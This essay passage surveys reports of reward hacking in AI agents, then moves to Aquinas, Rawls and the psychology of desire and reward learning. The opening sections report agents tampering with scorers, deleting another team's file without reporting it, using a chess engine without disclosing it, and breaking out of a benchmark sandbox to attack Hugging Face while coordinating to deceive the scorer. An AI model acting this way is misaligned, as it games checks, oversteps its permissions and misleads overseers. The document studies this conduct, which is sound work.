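Laboratory studies have shown that training can produce reward hacking. Testers also look for it in released models. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests that includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks.

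Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. It counted three kinds of behavior as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

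| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are rough. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so it may not differ much from GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

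As far as outsiders know, the developers trained all these models in broadly the same way, on text first and then with rewards. The spread in rates therefore suggests that the details of training matter a great deal, such as which tasks the developers rewarded and how often their graders detected cheating. If training by reward were enough to make an agent chase the signal, we would expect the rates to be closer together. Rates vary widely even among Google's models, from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell which details made the difference.

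Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a separate study of cybersecurity tasks, counting a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, and because it may have missed some cases, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. It also says AISI thinks cheating depends largely on training techniques and does not show a human-like intent to deceive.

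AISI's and Gray Swan's rates aren't comparable because they used different models, tasks and definitions. A single model's rate can also change with the setting. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) found that in networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

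These results qualify the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Cheating on small tasks is a reason to worry about large ones, but a model that behaves well on easy tasks may still cheat when it can't solve a harder one honestly.

### What cheating leaves open about aims

The agent that deleted the other team's file might have wanted a high score. It might equally have wanted to free up space and given no weight to the other team, or it might have learned a habit of taking the shortest route without wanting anything. All three would lead to the same deletion, so better detection would not show which explanation is right. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent has used one, without relying on human inspectors or AI judges, but this establishes only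 what the agent did.

Sometimes it isn't clear that the agent cheated. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that the test measured its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine, a program that finds strong moves, in all 20 games. It won 19, drew the other, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability, so he linked the words "your own ability" to a definition that told the model to rely on its own thinking. In five further games, the model read the definition, never used the engine, and lost.

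Five games is a small sample, and it is hard to explain the model's failure to mention the engine as an innocent misunderstanding. Still, if the model had been trying only to win, the definition should not have stopped it from using the engine. It might have been trying to follow the instructions, or it might have predicted that the grader would penalize using the engine once the rule was explicit.

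In July 2026, OpenAI agents came closer to seizing the signal. While taking part in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, they broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Agents that discuss how to deceive a scorer have some representation of it, which the CoinRun agent did not need. But their task was also to do well on the benchmark, so they may have cared about the score because it was their task and not because it was a reward.

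Outside tests, there is often no scorer to deceive. Reward Hacking in the Wild, a website that collects public complaints about AI agents, lists 3,607 unverified incidents. An AI classifier labeled 6.0 percent of them reward hacking and 43.4 percent overeagerness. The collection can't show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out cases where nothing went wrong. An essay about it, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, describes a deployed model as running a policy that training selected for scoring well. It then suggests that the model may try to infer what a grader wants in order to maximize its reward. That suggestion is about the model's aim and needs separate evidence.

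The motive for good behavior is just as ambiguous. The late version of o3, for example, was honest or not depending on what it believed would score well. Aquinas would ask whether a model kept its word because doing so was good or because of the honor it brought.

### Aims written in words

Developers now also describe in prose what they want a model to value. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character Anthropic intends for its Claude models and has a central role in their training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that the company had previously trained Claude on a list of simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. A spokesperson told Nolan that models need to understand why Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways.

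Askell and colleagues want Claude to be "broadly safe", meaning that it doesn't undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period, and "broadly ethical", which includes being honest and acting on good values. They don't start with a theory of goodness. They write, in a passage that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, that they care less about Claude's ethical theorizing than about its "ethical practice". They hope that Claude, like most people, can be ethical without first settling the philosophical questions.

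"Good values" is a much more open aim than a floor without litter because, like Aquinas's good in general, it doesn't specify which particular things are good. This matters for the Thomist claim that any score an engineer picks must be narrower than the good. If a second model scores answers by whether a good person would give them, the score is still a number, but its standard is as broad as the second model's learned concept of "good". The risk is that the first model learns to seem good to the second model instead of being good.

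Anthropic doesn't assume that writing the values down is enough to instill them. The company warns in the preface that Claude's behavior may not always match the document's ideals. Askell and colleagues explain that they prioritize safety over Claude's other ethical values mainly because they worry that their attempt to give Claude good values will fail.

### A good that can be described and revised

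Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a machine without feelings could in principle have a conception of its own good. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that citizens have two moral powers: a sense of justice, and the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of their good. This conception is a view of what is valuable in life and whom they are attached to.

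Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask what each part of the second power requires:

- Rawls assumes that every citizen has such a conception, so it can't require a philosophical theory or even complete consistency.
- A system could form a conception by composing a stable description of its values, goals and attachments, and revise it by amending the description.
- It would pursue the conception if the description reliably guided what it did across the relevant range of situations.
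- None of this requires feelings. An artist can devote herself to her work without caring whether it makes her happy, and she still has a conception of the good.

One objection is that nothing can be good *for* such a machine, just as showing a profit isn't good for a spreadsheet. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this assumes the disputed theory that only beings with feelings can be better or worse off. Rawls wanted an account of persons that people with different theories could share, so he could not assume this one. The reply works within Rawls's political philosophy, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

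They don't think present-day AI systems have either moral power, and they expect future systems to have them only if developers design for them. Rawls's citizens also exercise these powers over a whole life, and a chatbot that lasts for one conversation has no such life.

Aquinas would agree with them about the artist, because he also thinks people can seek a good without seeking the pleasure of having it. But he thinks delight always follows when they attain the good, so a being that could never delight in anything would have no will. By delight he means the will's rest in a good, which God and the angels have without bodies. A machine would not need bodily pleasure to meet this condition, but it would need something that could rest in a good.

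A Thomist's main reply is that someone can describe a good without being inclined to it. A biographer can understand a miser without caring about money, and correcting her book in a second edition need not make her care. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that people are directed to an end partly through the intellect, which knows it imperfectly, and partly through the will, which loves it. He adds that they seek the end only if they also hope to reach it.

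Howells-Whitaker and Lazar partly answer this reply by requiring a reliable disposition as well as a description. Aquinas would probably have to accept that a disposition is an inclination, since he says that even a stone has an appetite because it tends to fall. He would ask whether the inclination comes from understanding the thing as good. One could test part of this by changing the description and checking whether the system's conduct changes to match in many unrelated situations. If it does, the description is guiding the system somewhat as an understood good guides a will. But a thermostat's behavior also changes when someone turns its dial, so a Thomist would add that the system must understand the description and have its own reasons for revising it.

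Anthropic does most of the revising of Claude's aims. Askell and colleagues list several Claude models among the contributors to the constitution, so earlier models had some part in writing the description that shapes later ones. That is still different from a system revising its own aims because it has come to see them differently.

Released models sometimes fail even the simpler test, breaking rules they can state. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) finds that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat while referring to it in their reasoning.

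A man who explains why he shouldn't eat a cake while he is eating it has the same problem, but Aquinas still thinks the man has a will. In Aquinas's view, he wants his health as well as the cake, and passion has drawn his attention away from what he knows. Nobody has yet shown whether the model has any inclination to follow the rule it states, or whether training has only made that sentence likely at that point in the text.

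## Psychological evidence on how people want and choose

People who act against their own judgment, such as by eating cake they think they shouldn't, may be more common than the calm deliberators in Aquinas's examples. If people mostly want whatever has rewarded them before and think of reasons afterward, then Aquinas describes an ideal that few people meet, and a machine that falls short of it may not differ much from us. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied how rewards shape what people want and how well people know why they chose something.

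### Learning from surprise

Animals and people seem to learn mainly when something turns out better or worse than they expected. Researchers call the difference a reward prediction error. Suppose a woman rates the lunches at a café on a scale from 0 to 1. She expects 0.8 and gets a lunch worth 1, so the error is 0.2. One good lunch doesn't show that every lunch will be as good, so she corrects her expectation by only part of the error. The learning rate sets how large a part. If it is 0.1, then

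new expectation = 0.8 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.82

Another lunch worth 1 would produce an error of 0.18 and raise her expectation to 0.838. If the first lunch had been worth 0, the error would have been −0.8 and her expectation would have fallen to 0.72. She doesn't have to do any of this consciously.

The rule explains an effect called blocking. A rat learns that a light means food is coming. The experimenter then plays a sound along with the light, and food follows as before. The rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the light already predicted the food, so the food was not a surprise.

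In the 1980s Sutton, who later proposed the reward hypothesis, worked with Andrew Barto to extend the rule to events that unfold over time. Their method, temporal difference learning, calculates the error from one moment to the next:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward expected at a given moment, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Good news counts as an error even before any reward arrives, as when a waiter tells the woman that her favorite dish is back on the menu. Sutton and Barto drew on data about animals, and engineers have since used the method to train programs, so some of the similarity between animals and machines is by design.

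### What dopamine neurons signal

Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells use to signal to others. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared temporal difference learning with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and got a drop of fruit juice if it did. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discount, the formula gives these errors:

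| Case | When the light comes on | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 0 | +1 |
| After training, juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| After training, no juice | +1 | −1 |

The neurons matched this pattern. Before training, they fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and did not react to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, they fell nearly silent when the juice should have come. Between 55 and 80 percent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways. They also responded similarly to juice and to a morsel of apple, so the signal seemed to indicate how good something was but not what it was, as a reward does in machine learning.

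The review *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) counts this finding among the most replicated in neuroscience. Researchers have seen similar signals in other species and tasks. To test whether the signal causes learning, one team used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats. The rats then learned about a cue that they would otherwise have ignored because of blocking.

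Other findings fit the theory less well. Dopamine neurons that connect to different parts of the brain behave differently, and many don't signal prediction errors. Dopamine also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although a small change to the model can explain this. Some neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, which is an error about what arrived, not how much it was worth. The findings hardest to reconcile with the theory show that dopamine helps animals learn connections between events when no reward is involved.

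Some researchers now think that dopamine signals how much attention something deserves. Others think it helps animals learn what causes what, or signals errors in predictions of every kind. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* (Cone, Clopath and Shouval, 2024) keeps a role for learning from rewards but replaces the temporal difference model with one in which the brain also has to learn how to represent time.

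Researchers disagree about how seriously the newer results challenge the theory. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, which applies the theory to behavioral therapy for autism, describes the results as complicating it "without overturning it". Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will probably either improve the temporal difference model significantly or abandon it. The claim that dopamine signals only an amount of reward now looks too simple, though nobody doubts the original recordings.

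Even if the simple theory were true, it would not show that the monkey wants dopamine or wants to avoid errors. The dopamine signal changes connections in the monkey's brain, much as a reward changes a policy's weights, and the monkey reaches for the juice. A theory of how animals learn needs an added account of wanting before it can explain what they want.

### Desire as a product of reward learning

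The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed the reward theory of desire in his 2004 book, *Three Faces of Desire*, and developed it with Nomy Arpaly. According to this theory, a person wants something for its own sake if her brain treats it as a reward. Her brain treats it as a reward if thinking of it or perceiving it helps to produce the signal that drives reward learning. On this view, the desire is a lasting arrangement in the brain, so she still has it when she is asleep.

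Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, repeats the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back correctly and sees his partner smile. On the reward theory, if the smile makes his brain release a learning signal, he wanted the smile or something it signifies, such as her approval. Pober also discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds but gets no pleasure from it and can't say why he does it. Most people would not say that he wants the radios on. The reward theory explains why, since turning on a radio does nothing to his reward system.

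If this theory is right, human desires are states of the same kind of learning system that engineers build. They need not be desires for food or pleasure, because the brain could treat a friend's recovery or doing one's duty as a reward. People might therefore be able to want as wide a range of things as Aquinas thought, but the explanation of why they want them would be different. Aquinas thinks a mother wants her daughter to recover because she understands the recovery as good. On the reward theory, she wants it because of how her brain responds to it, whether or not she has judged it good.

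Pober accepts that desires belong to the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong part of it. Homer, for example, loved a candy bar as a child. Years later he sees one, his mouth waters, and he buys it, but it is much too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, he did not really want that candy bar, because his brain did not treat eating it as a reward. Pober finds this implausible. He argues that to want something is for the reward system to predict that it will be rewarding, because a desire has to move people to act before they have what they want, and only a prediction comes early enough to do that.

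In people with addictions, the reward system predicts more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder infer that such people act on a faulty prediction rather than a desire of their own, which partly excuses them morally. If the prediction is the desire, as Pober thinks, this excuse fails because they are acting on their own desire.

A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* questions the foundations of Schroeder's theory of desire. In ordinary speech, a reward is something people deserve or work for, but in psychology it is whatever makes behavior more likely to recur, even if the person doesn't notice it. Reinforcement learning explains rewards in the psychological sense, so it explains desire only if the two senses refer to the same thing. The reviewer also doubts Schroeder's claim that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants it only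 as a means of keeping her blood sugar and other bodily levels steady.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire is the action-based theory, which holds that to want tea is to be disposed to get some. The reward theory handles the Radioman case better, but it relies more on unsettled neuroscience.

### Goals that determine what is rewarding

Some psychologists think the reward theory is wrong about the source of value. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) starts from what it calls the reward paradox. A video game gives a program points, but nothing in nature does this for an animal. The taste of an apple is only a sensation, and the animal has to work out for itself what that taste is worth.

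They propose that it does so by measuring progress toward a goal. Reward is the distance to the desired state before an action, minus the distance afterward. Suppose a hiker is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, and we measure distance as we would on a map:

- Now: √(3² + 1²) = 3.16
- After 1 unit of water: √(2² + 1²) = 2.24, so the reward is 0.92
- After 1 unit of food: √(3² + 0²) = 3, so the reward is 0.16

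Water is worth nearly six times as much to her as food. If she had already drunk her fill, another unit of water would take her past the goal, and its reward would be negative. The reward from the same amount of water depends on how far she is from the goal.

Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea from thirst to goals such as health, moral worth or a career. A student decides to become a lawyer without calculating the total reward of every possible life. Passing an exam then becomes rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal.

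Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, argue that goals also affect what people notice and what they consider doing. A skier looking for friends and a skier racing through gates attend to different parts of the same slope, choose among different moves and find different results satisfying. In one experiment they describe, people had to reach either of two equally distant targets as fast as possible. After they picked one, an apparently random disturbance moved them closer to the other. They usually kept going toward the first, even though switching would have been faster.

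Aquinas's hungry man also faces two equal options, and the objector claims that he must take whichever looks best. These people did not take the option that best served the aim they had been given. The objector could reply that switching takes effort, so not switching still looked best to them. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly support part of that reply in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*. They argue that sticking to a goal saves mental effort, protects the goal from distraction and keeps people going when no reward is in sight.

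A later study, *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025), tested whether people can make something rewarding just by adopting it as a goal. Participants had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some rounds, they saw "+1" when they were right. In others, each trial began with two abstract images they had no prior reason to care about, labeled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and a correct answer produced the goal image.

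People learned from the images, but less well than from points. In the first experiment, with 54 participants, they did worse with images even when the same pair appeared throughout a round, and worse still as the number of pairs rose from one to four. The second experiment, with 51 participants, used simple shapes as images. Participants learned better when a single feature, such as being filled in, marked every goal than when they had to combine three features, although the number of images was the same. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people first hold a goal in working memory, the small amount someone can keep in mind at once, and gradually reduce it to a simple rule they can apply automatically.

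In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins describe such people as "hacking" the definition of reward. These people change what counts as a reward, so they aren't reward hacking in the engineer's sense.

A defender of the reward theory can accept these results. Participants may have wanted to do well and treated the image as a sign of success, just as Juan wanted approval and treated the smile as a sign of it. Ainslie (2024) argues that goals "must be based on patterns of reward", because natural selection works too slowly to supply the particular goals people pursue. Past need can also have a lasting effect on preference. *Reward Bases* describes fish that were either hungry or full when they first encountered a stimulus. Those that had been hungry chose it over an equally tasty alternative substantially more often. Because this effect lasted after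 the hunger had passed, distance to a present goal can't fully explain it.

Both sides also have trouble explaining where goals come from. If people choose goals for their rewards, and rewards depend on goals, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield admit they don't know how people set goals, and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary. Molinaro and Collins accept the circularity and think it may help explain habits and addiction, because achieving a goal makes people more likely to choose it again.

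Aquinas avoids the circle by holding that people want happiness by nature and choose everything else for its sake. Psychologists who put goals first agree that satisfaction follows from reaching an end, so the end can't simply be the satisfaction. But their evidence doesn't show that people understand their goals as good. Participants pursued the abstract images because an experimenter labeled them, and a chatbot will also pursue a goal that a user types in.

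### Wanting without liking

People usually enjoy what they want, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued for decades that wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed earlier research and studied how animals respond to rewards after losing dopamine. They concluded that dopamine gives things "incentive salience", which makes them attractive and worth pursuing. They rejected two other explanations, that dopamine produces pleasure and that it produces the learning of which things bring pleasure. Berridge (2006) compared the three explanations again in *The debate over dopamine's role in reward* and still favored incentive salience.

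Incentive salience depends on the state of the body. A rat may like sugar equally on two days but work harder for it on the day it is hungry. In addiction, wanting can grow while liking does not, so that someone craves a drug that no longer gives much pleasure.

Berridge's finding counts against Aquinas's claim that animals eat for the sake of pleasure. If Berridge is right, even a rat can pursue food without pleasure driving the pursuit. The finding is less of a problem for Aquinas's account of people because, like Berridge, he distinguishes desire for a good from delight in having it. But it weakens the quick argument that machines differ from people because they pursue things without enjoying them. People do this too, at least when they are addicted.

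A harder case for Aquinas is a man who craves a drug, doesn't enjoy it and sincerely judges that taking it is bad. Aquinas would place the craving in the man's sensitive appetite. Buying the drug takes planning, though, so the man's intellect is also at work. Aquinas has to say either that the man sees some good in taking the drug, such as relief from the craving, or that he isn't acting from his will. Relief is a plausible answer in many cases. But if craving alone can produce complicated behavior, planning is weaker evidence of a will than it seems, in both people and machines.

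### Explaining a choice one did not make

Aquinas thinks people act for reasons that they understand. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested how well people keep track of a choice and the reasons for it, using a card trick:

1. The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one he or she found more attractive.
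2. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table.
3. The participant picked it up and explained the choice.

Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of faces. For three pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had not chosen.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 percent. Including swaps they said afterward that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26 percent. Even when the faces looked quite different and participants could take as long as they liked to choose, they noticed no more than 27 percent at the time. Most went on to explain a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the face they had rejected had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found them as confident, detailed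 and emotional as the others.

Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterward had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were afraid to say so. Some explanations fit the face the participant had originally chosen. One participant who was handed a photo of a solemn woman said he chose her because she smiled. So participants did not invent all their reasons, though invented reasons can sound exactly like real ones.

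Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found a reverse effect in *The right face at the wrong place*. People rejected the face they wanted, with high confidence, when they had reached it through the wrong movement, and this mistake changed their later preferences. Apparently they sometimes judged whether they had got what they chose by their hand movement rather than by what they saw.

The choice in these experiments was trivial, since picking one face over another had no lasting consequences for the participants. A shopper who barely remembers which of two similar shirts she picked may remember very well why she left her job. Johansson and colleagues accept that people can form detailed intentions, and conclude only that we shouldn't take such intentions for granted in everyday decisions.

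The experiment also doesn't show that participants pointed without a reason. A man may have liked a woman's smile and forgotten it ten seconds later. Aquinas's account requires people to see some good in an option when they choose it, but not to report that good accurately afterward. The experiment is harder to reconcile with MacDonald's reading that people are free because they can judge their own judgments. If Anna asks herself why she wants the job she has been offered and unknowingly invents an answer, she isn't reviewing the judgment that moved her. A person's fluent explanation of a choice doesn't prove that the choice came from the reasons given, so we can't use it to show that people have something chatbots lack.

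### Passion, mood and habit

Aquinas did not think people usually think clearly when they choose. In New Advent's text on how the will is moved, an objector quotes Paul's complaint that he does the evil he does not want to do, and infers that passion compels the will. Aquinas answers that passion influences a man by making him judge something fitting that he would otherwise not.

Aquinas distinguishes two degrees of passion's influence. Sometimes anger or desire is so violent that a man loses the use of reason. Aquinas compares him to a madman and to animals, which have to follow their impulses, and says there is no movement of will in him. At other times passion clouds a man's reason without taking it over. He can't stop the desire from arising, but he can refuse to consent to it. He may be able to drive it away, or at least hold himself back, because the same thing seems different to him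 when he reasons about it than it does under passion.

In *On Evil*, Aquinas applies this to more lasting dispositions, quoting Aristotle's remark that the end looks different to different kinds of people. Psychologists have plenty of evidence for that, including a classic study, mentioned by Molinaro and Collins, in which Dartmouth and Princeton students watched the same football game and each group thought its own team had committed fewer fouls. Aquinas holds that such a disposition does not compel the will, because people can change it. An angry man, for example, can calm himself and then judge differently. Aquinas concedes that a habit is harder to remove than a passion, but he says that habit determines how people act mainly when something happens suddenly. Given time to deliberate, even someone with a strong habit can act against it.

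This account is realistic and consistent with most of what psychologists have found. Aquinas would expect cravings, biased judgments and routine behavior. But the account doesn't explain how the angry man comes to calm himself. He has to see some good in calming down while anger makes revenge look good, so the regress about what directs attention arises again.

### What could count against a capacity

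Aquinas can be defended against the charge of idealizing people mainly because he claims only that they have a capacity. They can look at a limited good from another side and turn it down, whether or not they often do. Failing to use this capacity doesn't show that they lack it, just as a pianist doesn't lose the ability to play when she falls asleep.

Evidence could still count against a capacity. If the pianist is awake, sits down at a working piano, badly wants to play and fails every time, she probably can't play. Findings about hurried, distracted or indifferent people are weak evidence about Aquinas's claim, because the relevant evidence would similarly come from people who are calm, have time to think and have a strong reason to reconsider. If they could never change their minds by thinking of something new, he would be wrong.

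By this standard, choice blindness isn't strong evidence against Aquinas. Participants had no reason to check whether the experimenter was cheating. They detected more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, and Johansson and colleagues note that once people caught one swap, they became suspicious and watched more closely. So they seem to have had an unused ability to keep track of their choices. A better test would warn participants about the trick and pay them for each swap they caught. In the experiments with abstract images, people struggled as the number of goals grew, which suggests that the capacity is limited. Aquinas could accept this limit, because turning down a cake requires thinking of only one other consideration.

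Aquinas's account of passion makes the claim harder to test. If a man gives in to a craving for a drug, Aquinas can say either that the man could have resisted or that passion had suspended his reason and left him no will to exercise. These two answers cover every possible failure, so a defender needs a way to tell the cases apart that doesn't depend on whether the man gave in. One could ask whether he would have put off taking the drug if a police officer had walked in or a friend had offered him fifty dollars to wait. If so, his reason was still partly free. If no threat or offer would have made a difference, it probably wasn't.

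This test detects only whether a man responds to reasons. Someone whose choices followed necessarily from his desires and beliefs could pass it, because the officer's arrival changes what he believes. The test can't show that he could have refused the drug with everything else the same. Scientists could weaken that stronger claim by predicting people's decisions from earlier brain activity, including those made after long reconsideration. Predicting most decisions would not be enough, since Aquinas accepted that astrologers could do that. Dopamine recordings from monkeys working for juice fall far short of the evidence needed.

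The same standard has to apply to machines, including chatbots that break rules they have just stated. For both people and machines, we would have to look at what they can do in favorable conditions and at what produces that ability.

Aquinas's claim about the last end needs a different defense, and the charge of idealization is harder to answer here, because he thinks that people always want everything for the sake of that end, not just that they can. Juechems and Summerfield describe people as trying to balance several goals, and often acting next on their most urgent need. They call this balance "wellbeing", and a Thomist might say that people want it in everything they do. But a hiker who drinks because she is thirsty and eats because she is hungry may reach this balance without ever having wanted it.
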